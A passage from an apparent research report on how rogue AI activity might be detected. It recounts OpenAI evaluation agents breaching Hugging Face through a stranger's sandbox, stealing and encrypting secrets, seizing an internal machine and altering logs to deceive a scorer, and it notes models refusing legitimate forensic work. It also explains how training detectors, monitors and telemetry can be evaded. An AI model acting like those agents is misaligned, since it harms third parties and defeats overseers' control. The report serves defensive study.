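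Hugging Face also used AI to investigate. Its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) groups the agents' recovered actions into about 6,280 clusters (quoted at length in Schneier on Security, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). The agents had encrypted much of what they sent, so a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets they had taken, according to noze. The investigators had to reproduce the encryption key to find the rest.

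The first models that Hugging Face tried refused much of this work. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. An investigator has to submit real attack commands for analysis, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish this from a request to carry out an attack. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and completed in hours an analysis that it says usually takes days. It argues that defenders need AI to keep pace with attacks like this one, but that is a separate question from whether they need agents that can pursue a rogue AI on their own.

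The thousands of automated actions, spread over many short-lived sandboxes, pointed to a system of AI agents, but Hugging Face couldn't tell from the evidence whose agents they were. On 16 July the company still didn't know which model powered them, or whether it was a hosted model or one that the attacker had downloaded.

### A sandbox that belonged to someone else

The agents attacked Hugging Face through a sandbox rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal, not directly from OpenAI's addresses. The customer was using the sandbox to run a related benchmark and had left it open to the internet without requiring a login. Forlini says the agents never compromised Modal's own infrastructure.

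The companies' records differ slightly on when this began. In Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents were running commands there at 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI lists the first command at 08:30.

The agents' use of the sandbox is the part of the case most like cryptojacking, since somebody else was paying for the machine. But the models kept running at OpenAI, and the sandbox only carried out their commands and relayed their traffic. This takes very little computing, so it might not have triggered a spending alarm, and a detector for AI inference would have found none on the sandbox. OpenAI mentions no alarm from either Modal or its customer.

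The sandbox also hid the source of the attack, because its address led to Modal's customer and not to OpenAI. The agents passed commands and results through ordinary public websites. According to noze, these sites have good reputations, so contacting them doesn't trigger the kind of alarm that contacting a known mining pool would.

While shutting out the agents, Hugging Face retrieved some of their logs from the sandbox and used them to reconstruct the attack. If the agents had deleted the logs or used a machine that Hugging Face couldn't reach, the reconstruction would have been much less complete.

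### OpenAI's earlier warnings

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the intrusion but missed some warning signs and didn't act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

The clearest alert came on 27 June, two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face. A monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program checks machines on a network for services that will accept a connection. OpenAI's responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and a route through the network. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

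OpenAI doesn't explain this advice. One possible reason is that searching a network for weaknesses looks like normal behaviour in a test of hacking ability. An innocent explanation was available, as it would be for a mining alert at a company that mines legally. That explanation was only partly right, because the agents were taking the test but were also attacking systems outside it.

The warning on 5 July came when the internal service stopped working because the agents had used it so heavily. Responders discovered that someone had gained administrator access to the service, took it offline and reported the flaw to the software's maker. They closed the routes they knew about. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents regained internet access just after midnight that night.

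Staff had treated the incident as a software flaw and hadn't grasped the significance of agents using it to work together. Another OpenAI team had seen this happening in late May, so the company had the evidence it needed, but it was spread among different people. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the message board's existence and significance weren't apparent to the leaders who handled the July incident.

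### How OpenAI found itself responsible

An alert about other activity finally led responders to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 19 July, six days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face, OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual calls to the system that controls access to resources. The calls involved roles belonging to the internal service that the agents had attacked before. Responders connected the calls to ExploitGym, this time as part of an attack on OpenAI's own research machines.

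Responders took about five and a half hours to stop evaluations. During that time the agents gained full control of a machine and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI doesn't report that the agents interfered with the tool, but a more careful intruder might have done so first.

While investigating, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that the agents had used. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own intrusion. When OpenAI received this reply, it realised that both companies were investigating the same incident, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on a talk by OpenAI.

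The matching credentials alone might not have proved the connection, because some Hugging Face users' credentials were already exposed on the internet and two unrelated intruders could have found the same ones. But Hugging Face had also found the outside storage account and the network name of OpenAI's internal service. All three matches would be very hard to explain as a coincidence.

Hugging Face might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI by itself, since it had OpenAI's network name in its evidence. OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the name or understood what it was. OpenAI discovered the attack through the alert of 19 July, which would not have happened if the agents had stopped when Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

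### Would a better alarm have helped?

OpenAI now makes more use of chain-of-thought monitoring, in which software examines a model's written reasoning as well as its actions. OpenAI says that if the current system had been running in July, it would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This is plausible, because one agent wrote that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and a monitor that read that far would very likely have flagged it. But OpenAI revised its monitoring after studying this incident, so the incident isn't an independent test of the current system, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate.

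A page would also have helped only if the staff had acted on it, and on 27 June they hadn't. If a detector flags a share d of abusive workloads, and staff act in time on a share e of those flags, the share they stop is

d × e.

A detector with a detection rate of 95% would stop fewer than half of abusive workloads if staff acted on half of its true alerts. Raising the detection rate can lower the share of true alerts that staff act on, because staff who see more false alarms learn to dismiss alerts.

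OpenAI has tried to raise e with a rule that responders should pause an activity if they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert about it is false. The rule will interrupt some innocent experiments. It might also have made little difference on 27 June, when the responders knew that the alert was real but didn't think it was serious enough to stop the evaluation.

### Comparing the alarms

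Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged network traffic that broke its rules. Hugging Face's system linked several unusual events, and OpenAI's flagged strange access requests. None of these alerts detected that somebody was running or training a model. Both developers were supposed to be doing that, and only the agents' use of their tools was unauthorized.

Ordinary security alerts should therefore work best against a rogue AI that has to break into something. An AI that needs credentials, a route to the internet or someone else's machine will probably have to do things that security teams already watch for. An AI that only uses more of the computing power it already has might not trigger any of these alerts.

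The delays are hard to compare because they are measured from different starting points. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by about 2.4 days after its server first disclosed internal data. OpenAI's alert of 19 July came more than eight days after that disclosure, and OpenAI took another day to make the connection. It shut down the evaluation three weeks after the port-sweep alert. For ROME, there is no starting time to measure from.

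In both cases, identifying the model required records that only its developer had. Alibaba Cloud could see that the traffic came from the training servers, but the team needed its own training logs to trace the traffic to ROME. Hugging Face had logs of thousands of the intruder's actions and still couldn't name the model until OpenAI got in touch. A cloud provider that suspects a rogue AI will often need the developer to cooperate and to have kept good logs.

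The logs must also be accurate, and OpenAI's agents tried to falsify theirs. METR found altered records of tool use in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. In one, the record showed a harmless command while the machine ran a different one. All the alterations METR saw were small tests, apparently meant to deceive the automatic scorer rather than human investigators. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors see. Because METR worked from transcripts that OpenAI supplied, the two findings are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different logs or different kinds of alteration.

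ROME's developers investigated by matching alerts to the agent's logs. An agent that can change its own logs could defeat this method by replacing the command behind each alert with a harmless one. A network log on a separate system would still show the connection. Alibaba Cloud's firewall provided such a record, and ROME would have had to compromise the firewall to erase it.

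## Experiments in recognising AI training from telemetry and power draw

The alerts in the ROME and OpenAI cases didn't depend on recognising AI work, but a provider may be able to recognise at least training, because it puts a distinctive load on the chips. Three 2026 studies tried to detect this load, one in readings from the GPU, one in the current through the GPU's power cable, and one in the simulated power draw of a whole data centre. The researchers wanted to help governments enforce limits on large training runs, so they usually assume the evader is a company, but a rogue AI that trained a model would leave the same traces.

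### Why training leaves a physical trace

A model produces output by running a forward pass, in which its weights transform the input step by step. Inference consists only of forward passes. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the model's error, and then an update to the weights.

The backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass. If a forward pass on some text takes C operations, a training step on the same text takes about

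C + 2C = 3C,

and roughly three times the energy. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, call this a fundamental constraint, because nobody can train a model without the extra work. But someone who measures only energy doesn't know how much text the chip processed. An inference server that handles three times as much text would use about as much energy as the training run.

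The mix of calculation and memory traffic doesn't reliably distinguish training from other work either. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 deliberately difficult configurations of non-training work on one type of GPU, and 101 of them had a mix within the range for training. Detectors therefore also look at how the readings change over time.

During training, the forward and backward passes keep the chip's calculating units busy, whereas the weight update probably depends more on how fast the chip can move data to and from memory. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the current dips briefly during the update and then fluctuates mostly at low frequencies. They consider this pattern the clearest sign of training.

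Training on many chips also follows a repeating cycle. Each chip processes its share of the data, exchanges results with the others, and waits until all are ready for the next step. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, put this cycle at about a second, with power falling by about 30% during the exchange. Because the chips are synchronised, their power swings add up, so the combined swing of N chips is N times that of one. Independent fluctuations partly cancel and grow only as √N. For 10,000 chips, the combined swing is 10,000 times that of one chip if they are synchronised, but only about 100 times if they fluctuate independently.

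Inference usually has no such rhythm, because users send requests at irregular times. *From Servers to Sites* (2026), a study meant to help data centres plan their electricity supply, describes GPUs that shift rapidly between reading prompts (which takes heavy computation), generating answers (which draws less power) and sitting idle.

### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari used NVML, Nvidia's standard tool for monitoring its GPUs. Once a second, they recorded how busy the processor and its memory were, how much memory was in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the rate of data transfer in each direction. These readings reveal nothing about the customer's data or the model's weights, and collecting them doesn't measurably slow the work.

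The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200, for a total of about 117 GPU-hours. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers disguised 421 of the training runs.

A random forest trained on 166 statistics from each 30-second window of readings was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether the GPU was training. It detected 98.9% of the windows in which the GPU was training and raised a false alarm on 3.06% of the others. Five-second windows worked almost as well.

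The paper introduces these figures as a test without disguises, but they cover 1,396 of the 1,404 runs, so they must include nearly all the disguised ones. The random forest could also have trained on other runs of the programs it was tested on, a weakness that the mining studies shared. In a stricter test on undisguised work, the researchers tested the classifier on each program after leaving that program out of the training data. Average accuracy was still 97.6%, so the classifier seems to have learned something general about AI training.

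The classifier also worked on GPU models it had not been trained on. The researchers held out each of nine models in turn and trained it on the other eight. Accuracy was 99.8% on the B200 and 100% on every other held-out model. Gangwal and colleagues, by contrast, had found that a mining profile from one processor model was useless on another. The variety of the training data probably explains the better result, because classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre chips.

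A false-alarm rate of 3.06% is high for continuous monitoring. A GPU that runs inference all day produces 2,880 separate 30-second windows, which would mean about

2,880 × 0.0306 ≈ 88

false alarms a day. They would probably cluster, with a few unusual programs causing many of them and most programs causing none. A provider could reduce them by setting a higher threshold, but would then miss more training.

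Rahman and Tajdari mention that the test also left out some common kinds of innocent work, such as data processing and inference for many users at once, which is how a popular chatbot runs. They tested only Nvidia chips, on machines with at most eight GPUs, whereas the largest AI developers train on many thousands.

### The current in a power cable

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the wires that supply power to a single Nvidia H200. The probe senses the magnetic field around the wires, and the researchers sampled its output about 10 million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings, ten of each workload. The workloads were inference and three types of training on each of 17 open-weight language models, plus 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle GPU.

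Their classifier, also based on random forests, sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work. It was right about 97% of the time on models that weren't in its training data. Always guessing "training", the most common answer, would have been right 55% of the time.

The very fast sampling was largely unnecessary. Nearly all the signal was at frequencies below 20,000 cycles a second, and the classifier was still about 95% accurate with only 38,000 readings a second. A cheaper sensor might therefore be enough, though it would still have to take readings far more often than NVML sampled once a second.

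The experiment favoured the classifier, partly because every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, the clearest sign of training. If a training step took longer than five seconds, a recording could miss the update, and a monitor would need to record for longer.

The inference workloads were also unusual because the models only read prompts and never generated text, whereas a chatbot spends much of its time generating answers. Generating text draws less power than reading prompts, and the study didn't test whether the classifier would recognise it as inference. The researchers also used only one GPU, so they don't know whether other chips would give similar results.

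### The rhythm at a building's meter

A probe on every GPU would be expensive, and an outside inspector may only have access to the building's electricity supply. Kimpson and colleagues studied whether a single meter there could detect training. They had no measurements from a real data centre, so they simulated one. Their model of training comes from Ko and Zhu, who used published measurements to study how AI affects the electricity grid. Kimpson and colleagues built the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against measurements.

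In the simulated data centre, one main job had 90% of the peak power, and four small training jobs and four fine-tuning jobs (further training of a finished model) shared the rest. The detector had to use five minutes of meter readings, taken 20 times a second, to decide whether the main job was training or inference.

A training run's rhythm speeds up and slows down, because every step waits for the slowest chip, and heat, faults or a congested network can slow a chip for hours. This makes the rhythm harder to find than a perfectly steady one, which would appear as a peak at one frequency. The researchers therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy that can follow a moving frequency.

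The software divides the five minutes into 36 overlapping frames and measures the power of the fluctuations at each frequency. It then looks for a path through the frames, with one frequency in each, that gives the highest score

V = (S − M) / 36.

For each frame, the software takes the logarithm of the ratio between the power at the chosen frequency and the median power in that frame. S is the sum of these logarithms. M is the total distance the path moves between frames, in steps of 1/16 of a cycle per second. A drifting rhythm scores well because the path can follow it with small moves. The strongest frequencies in random noise jump around, so a path that followed them would lose too many points. In one example, simulated inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

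With the threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector found every training run at moderate drift and 96% at the largest drift tested. A simpler test for a fixed frequency found 98% of steady runs but only 23% of runs with moderate drift. These rates come from 200 simulated traces of each kind, so a 1% false-alarm rate means two false alarms, and the true rate could be noticeably higher or lower.

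The meter can be ordinary, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, the detection rate fell to 33%. Equipment that smooths a data centre's power draw to protect the grid could also hide the rhythm, and the meter would then have to sit between that equipment and the chips.

The simulation probably overstates how easily innocent work can be told apart from training. In a separate test, Kimpson and colleagues simulated five non-training loads with a regular cycle, including inference requests that arrived at fixed intervals and a repetitive non-AI program. They tried three classifiers that used more information than the path score, and each classified at least 97% of the traces from every load as training. The researchers conclude that the meter detects a periodic schedule, not training itself. The 1%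 false-alarm rate therefore applies only to inference like theirs, and the rate could be far higher in a building with a lot of regular batch work.

A power meter is also a poor measure of how much computing took place. The power draw P is approximately

P = rF + P₀,

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each one takes, and P₀ covers cooling and other overheads. The meter shows only P. If r could be anywhere between one and two units, the same reading could come from twice as many operations at one extreme as at the other.

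Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used Nvidia A100s to measure the largest amount of hidden computing that a power record can't rule out, as a share of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case the share was 116%, which is possible because hidden work can use a less precise format, in which chips perform more operations per second. It fell to 5.9% under the strictest conditions, in which an inspector could, for example, rerun the declared work and compare the power draw. If the same share applied to a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, it could still hide the work of 590 GPUs, which is a lot of computing for a rogue AI.

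### How much disguise helps, and what it costs

All three teams also tried to hide training from their own detectors. The table shows how well the detectors performed and the overhead of the most successful disguise.

| | Rahman and Tajdari | Gargiulo and Kulp | Kimpson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of disguise | 20 | 4 | 8 |
| Detection of most disguises | 92.2% on average | 99–100% for three of the four | At least 95% in 43 of 46 settings |
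| Detection of the hardest disguise | 42.6% | 48–88% | 27% of five-minute windows |
| Cost of the hardest disguise | Not measured | Training 34–69% slower | No slower, but 93% more computing for the same result |

Rahman and Tajdari's figures come from testing the classifier on each disguise after training it on all the others. A classifier trained only on ordinary work detected no cases of one disguise and only 6% of another, while a classifier trained on examples of a disguise detected every case of it. A provider would therefore need to keep collecting examples of new disguises.

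The classifier detected 87.4% of one kind of disguise and 42.6% of another when the evader knew how it worked. Its average across the other kinds was 95.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp give the average over all 20 as 98.2%, but that is the accuracy in the first study's main test. The classifier also missed about 41% of one disguise designed without knowledge of how it worked. Disguises that spread training over several GPUs were the easiest to detect, at 99.6% or more, which is encouraging because a large model needs many GPUs.

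Gargiulo and Kulp later added a rule based on the dip in current during the weight update. It raised detection of the disguise that was hardest to detect from 48–88% to 98–100%. But they designed the rule after seeing how that disguise had evaded their classifier, so it may work less well against a new disguise. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on recordings that they hadn't used to set its threshold.

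Kimpson and colleagues are the only ones of the three who combine many short windows into a decision about a whole run. For each five-minute window, they find the share p of innocent windows that score at least as high, and calculate

e = 1 / (2√p).

They multiply these values together as the windows arrive and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. The average value of e for an innocent window is 1, so if the windows are independent, an innocent run has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever causing an alarm. Five windows in a row with p = 0.01 would each give e = 5, and their product of 3,125 would set off the alarm within 25 minutes. A window with nothing suspicious can cut the product by up to half.

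This test flagged 44% of simulated runs with the hardest-to-detect disguise within an hour and 87% within a day. Nearly all the remaining runs would have gone undetected however long the test continued. Longer monitoring therefore helps catch most disguised runs, but some resemble legitimate workloads too closely for this method to distinguish them.

The costs are hard to compare. Rahman and Tajdari say that the remaining ways of hiding would be uneconomic for the largest training runs, but they didn't measure any loss of speed. Gargiulo and Kulp report losses for four models, ranging from 28.1% to 69.3% over all their disguises. A loss of 69.3% means that training takes

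1 / (1 − 0.693) ≈ 3.3

times as long. In the third study, the hardest disguise didn't slow the GPU, but the model learned less from each piece of text. It needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, or 81% more after the researchers adjusted the training settings to suit it. They measured this on a very small language model, with 30 million weights, so the cost for a large model could be quite different.

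These costs would matter less to a thief than to a company that pays for its GPUs. Cryptojackers already cost their victims far more than they earn, and a rogue AI on stolen machines could care just as little about waste. But it would have to hold the machines for longer or steal more of them, which would give the owner more time to notice the bill.

### Whether anyone can trust the readings

The first study assumes that the readings are genuine. This is fairly reasonable if the evader is a customer renting a GPU, because the provider controls the underlying machine and can collect the readings there. But an evader who runs the data centre also controls the software that reports them. Rahman and Tajdari say an inspector would then need a way to read the GPU that the operator can't alter, digitally signed readings, protection against old readings being sent again, and proof that nobody had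 replaced the monitoring program.

Kimpson and colleagues write in their paper on covert computing that tamper-resistant ways of reading a chip don't exist yet. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) adds that even Nvidia's H100 has no sealed usage log, and that anyone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters.

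A rogue AI on a rented virtual machine would have to break into the provider's own systems to change readings taken there. It might gain the necessary control more easily if it were running on its developer's computers. OpenAI's agents gained full control of one of the company's research machines in July 2026, though OpenAI doesn't report that they tampered with GPU readings.

An inspector could protect the monitoring program by running it in a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor meant to keep programs and data safe even from the computer's owner. The Confidential VMs that block Google's memory scan use this kind of technology. Monfared and colleagues point out that attackers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's versions, and that Nvidia's doesn't claim to resist advanced physical attacks. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI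 Governance*, sees promise in the approach but is unsure whether its security assumptions are acceptable.

Monfared and colleagues suggest that an inspector test the GPU from outside by sending it a puzzle at an unpredictable time and measuring how long the correct answer takes. A chip that is busy with something else should answer late. The puzzle can be the hash puzzle that miners solve or a set of large matrix multiplications, which make up more than 90% of the calculation in language models. The researchers call the results indicators, not proof. Even a reliable result would show only that the GPU was busy, not what it was doing. The puzzles also use power and computing time.

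Meters outside the computer avoid the problem of forged GPU counters, because a program can change their readings only by changing the computation it runs. The meters still have to be installed and protected from tampering. An outside inspector would need legal authority to do this, as Gargiulo and Kulp note, whereas a cloud provider could fit meters in its own buildings.

An outside meter can also check the GPU's own readings. Rahman and Tajdari plugged a desktop computer into a smart plug that recorded its power draw. In ordinary work, the total rose and fell almost exactly with the power the GPU reported, and the rest of the computer used about 68–80 watts. Under some disguises, the rest of the computer used 180–230 watts. The smart plug recorded this extra power, which NVML doesn't measure. Forged GPU readings could cause a similar mismatch, unless the forger also made the computer draw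 the matching amount of power.

### Training that nobody approved

All of these detectors are designed to detect training, but none shows whether anyone approved it. In a data centre that only serves finished models, any training would be suspicious. Kimpson and colleagues simulated roughly this situation, with an operator that has declared that it runs inference. In a data centre where many customers train models, the provider would have to compare the detector's results with a list of approved jobs.

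Suppose that a provider has 10,000 GPUs, of which 4,000 are running approved training and 5 are running training that nobody approved. With the rates that Rahman and Tajdari report, their classifier would flag about 3,956 of the approved GPUs, all 5 of the others, and 183 GPUs that aren't training at all. If the provider ignores every GPU with an approved training job, 188 remain, and the precision is

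5 / 188 ≈ 2.7%.

The list of approved jobs removes most of the false alarms, but staff would still have more than 180 alarms to investigate in one 30-second period. Checking each GPU repeatedly would help if the false alarms were random, but not if the same programs caused them every time. The list would also miss an AI that ran its own training inside an approved job.

A small training run could go undetected in a building's power readings. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, each of the eight background jobs uses about 1% of the peak power, and the detector treats them as benign. If a rogue AI fine-tuned a copy of itself on that scale, the run would look like another background job. The researchers acknowledge that it would take other evidence to work out which job produces a rhythm in the power draw and how large that job is.

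A different approach is to check whether a GPU is running the program it is supposed to run. *ShadowScope* (2025) describes a system that compares a GPU program's behaviour with recordings of known good runs to detect attacks that interfere with the program's calculations. A developer could perhaps check its scheduled training jobs in the same way, which would come closer to detecting unauthorized work than a general training detector does. The developer would need a reference recording of every approved program, which is feasible for a service that runs the same model all day but much harder for researchers who change their code every hour.

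### Recognising inference

A rogue AI might never train anything, because it needs only inference to keep running or to run more copies of itself. The three studies use inference mainly as an example of benign work that a training detector should ignore, so a detector that worked as intended would not flag a rogue AI that only ran inference.

Their methods can still recognise inference to some extent. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier distinguishes it from non-AI work as well as from training. Its average F1-score over the three categories is 0.955. Even if the other two categories had perfect scores, the score for inference would have to be at least

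3 × 0.955 − 2 = 0.865.

Rahman and Tajdari describe a version of their classifier that first decides whether a GPU is running AI at all. A provider could use this version to find a language model on an account that is supposed to render video, though the customer may have started a new project.

*Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) studies inference directly, using a GPU's hardware counters to check the size of the running model. For example, a customer who pays for a large model might want proof that the provider isn't substituting a smaller one. The number of operations in each matrix multiplication depends on the model's dimensions, and the amount of data the GPU loads gives further evidence of size. The published code appears to search for a model below the claimed minimum size that could have produced the same counts, and to accept the claim if it finds none. A similar search can check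 a claimed maximum. The researchers tested claims 25% above and below the true size on two consumer GPUs and an H100.

Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave is 87–93% accurate, but that collecting its counts adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time. A task that normally takes one minute would take 13 to 54 minutes. The delay comes from the software that reads the counters, which Nvidia designed for debugging programs rather than for constant use. At this speed, a provider could run occasional checks but could not monitor every customer continuously.

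An observer may also be able to identify a model's design from outside the computer. *ModelSpy* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs the structure of a running model from a GPU's electromagnetic emissions. *Reverse engineering the memory layout of GPU inference*, an undated forum post, reports using a GPU's performance data to work out how an inference program arranges its memory. A developer whose model was stolen could perhaps use such methods to recognise a copy, if it could get close enough to the right machine. They would be less useful for an open-weight model, because many honest customers may run the same one.

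*LLM-PowerTrace* (2026) adds measured data for testing detectors of inference. It contains GPU power recordings from both fine-tuning and inference, with readings about ten times a second and a record of the requests the GPUs were handling. This rate is fast enough to capture a cycle of about a second, so researchers could use the recordings to check the model of inference that Kimpson and colleagues had to invent. However, the recordings come from the GPUs' own sensors and don't show what a building's meter would record.

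Better data would not help much with the hardest case, a rogue AI running extra copies of its developer's model on the developer's own GPUs. Authorized and unauthorized copies have the same design, do the same kind of calculation and may draw the same power. The developer would have to notice that more copies were running than it had started.

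## Proposals to make cloud providers verify customers and report AI workloads

A detector can't show whether anyone allowed a workload, so the customer or the AI developer has to provide that information. Several proposals would make cloud providers collect it in advance by checking who their customers are and, for the largest jobs, what they intend to run. The proposals mostly target hostile states and companies that evade regulation, but a rogue AI would face the same checks if it opened its own account.

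### Four roles for a provider

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud providers to banks, which already have to identify their customers, keep records and block some transactions. The paper gives providers four roles. As a securer, the provider protects the models and data on its machines from theft. As a record keeper, it logs who used which machines and for how long. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and their claims about what they are running. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off customers who break the rules.

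Record keeping is the easiest role for providers, because they already keep most of the data for billing and maintenance. They can also easily cut off an account, but stopping a particular model is much harder. Heim and colleagues, whose examples include an AI that spreads like a computer worm, conclude that providers can't yet single out such a model without looking at customers' code or data.

The verifier's role comes closest to establishing whether someone authorized a workload. Customers would declare what they intend to run on any cluster large enough to train a leading model, and the provider would compare the declaration with its own measurements. If a developer declared only inference but the machines seemed to be training a model, the provider would ask why, and the developer might discover a job that none of its staff had approved. But an AI that controlled the account could write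 the declaration itself. An AI could also avoid a mismatch by running extra copies of a model inside a declared inference job.

Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if a flag can lead to a report to a regulator.

### What the bill can rule out

Heim and colleagues divide a provider's data into five kinds, partly on the basis of interviews with six providers.

| Data | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
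|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Machines ordered and hours used | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some do | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code, training data and settings | No | Not applicable |

The order and the hours don't show what a customer ran, but they put a ceiling on it. A customer who rents N chips for t seconds, each capable of r operations a second, can't have used more than N × r × t operations. If r is 10¹⁵, roughly the speed of an Nvidia H100, then 1,000 chips can perform at most

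1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2,592,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴

operations in 30 days. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its initial reporting threshold for training at 10²⁶ operations. The provider could therefore rule out a reportable training run from the bill alone.

A rogue AI would probably stay far below this threshold. With 100 such chips, it could perform at most 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, or about 3% of the threshold, and inference wouldn't count towards the total.

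Measuring how much computing is used for inference could help a developer find extra copies of its own model. Heim and colleagues note that this usage reflects how many copies are running and how fast. If the developer knew how much computing its approved copies should use, it could look for an excess, though normal changes in demand might hide a small one.

### The Commerce Department's proposal

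The Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would require American cloud providers to take on some of these roles. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued the proposal, points out that other industries already have similar "know your customer" rules.

Each provider would need a written programme for identifying customers. The provider would collect every customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses, and verify the identities of foreign customers. If the customer is a company, the provider would also have to identify its beneficial owners, meaning individuals who exercise substantial control over the company or own at least 25% of it. The rule would also cover free trials. Providers would keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account. Foreign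 companies that resell American cloud services would have to run similar checks.

Providers could choose how to verify customers, as long as their methods gave them a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The department estimated that checking a new customer would take about 20 minutes of a manager's time and cost $39.

Providers would also have to report large training runs by foreign customers within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. Each report would identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, the type of chip and the customer's measures for protecting the model's weights. The proposal left the size threshold for reporting to later rules.

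The duty to report depends on what the provider knows. Knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable, and a provider couldn't escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts. The provider would also have to tell the department what tools it used to detect large training runs, but the proposal doesn't prescribe any. All four of the proposal's examples begin with an agreement or investment between companies rather than suspicious machine readings, so a provider might be able to rely largely on what its customers said.

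Providers could seek an exemption from the identity checks by running an approved programme against abuse. The programme would look for warning signs, including unusual account activity and complaints from victims, and the provider would then contact the customer or suspend the account. Such a programme might work better than identity checks against a rogue AI, because it continues after the account is open and also applies to American customers. Exempt providers would still have to file the reports on training.

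### Objections and current status

In 2021, before the plan included AI training, the Department of Commerce received 21 comments on an earlier notice. Most commenters expected the rule to burden providers. Some thought it would fail because malicious users know how to avoid identity checks. Others feared that the government's proposed power to restrict customers from particular countries would drive business to foreign competitors. Some opposed any exemptions.

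The department tried to reduce the burden by letting providers design their own checks and by not requiring them to verify national identification numbers. These concessions probably also make the checks easier to evade.

The department estimated that the checks would cost the industry between about $78,000 and $71.5 million a year. The range is wide mainly because the department didn't know how many companies resell cloud services, and it estimated that between 25 and 1,837 companies would be affected. After the department published the 2024 text, BSA, a software trade group, asked for changes to the identification programme, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024).

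The consultation closed on 29 April 2024, and no final rule appears to have followed. Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* lists the department as still processing the responses. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, which uses a March 2025 copy of the proposal, describes the rule as not yet enacted.

The proposal has also lost part of its legal basis. President Trump's executive order of January 2021 called for the identity checks, while Biden's 2023 order called for the training reports and the checks by foreign resellers. According to a March 2026 notice on govinfo, the US government's document site, Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the 2021 order is still among the measures taken under a continuing national emergency. The department could still finish the rule on identity checks, but it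 would probably need new authority to require training reports.

### Training split across several providers

A developer could avoid a reporting threshold by splitting a training run into smaller jobs across different providers. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could detect this if they pooled their records. They propose a method but don't test it on real or simulated workloads.

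The method assumes that fewer than ten providers can train leading models and that each can measure the operations, speed and network traffic of every job. It also assumes that providers verify their customers and report large jobs to one another or to a regulator, and that the developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

Each provider first classifies its own jobs by comparing three measures with set thresholds: a job's total operations, its operations per second and the network bandwidth between its machines. A job that meets all three thresholds is classed as training, one that meets one or two as potential training, and the rest as neither. For total operations, Seferis and Fist suggest a threshold of 10²⁴, a hundredth of the figure in Biden's order, so that the pieces of a divided run are also caught. The next step is to add up all of a customer's suspected jobs.

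They would set the speed threshold so low that anyone who stayed below it would need at least three years to train a leading model. For a run of 10²⁶ operations, that means about

10²⁶ / 94,600,000 ≈ 10¹⁸

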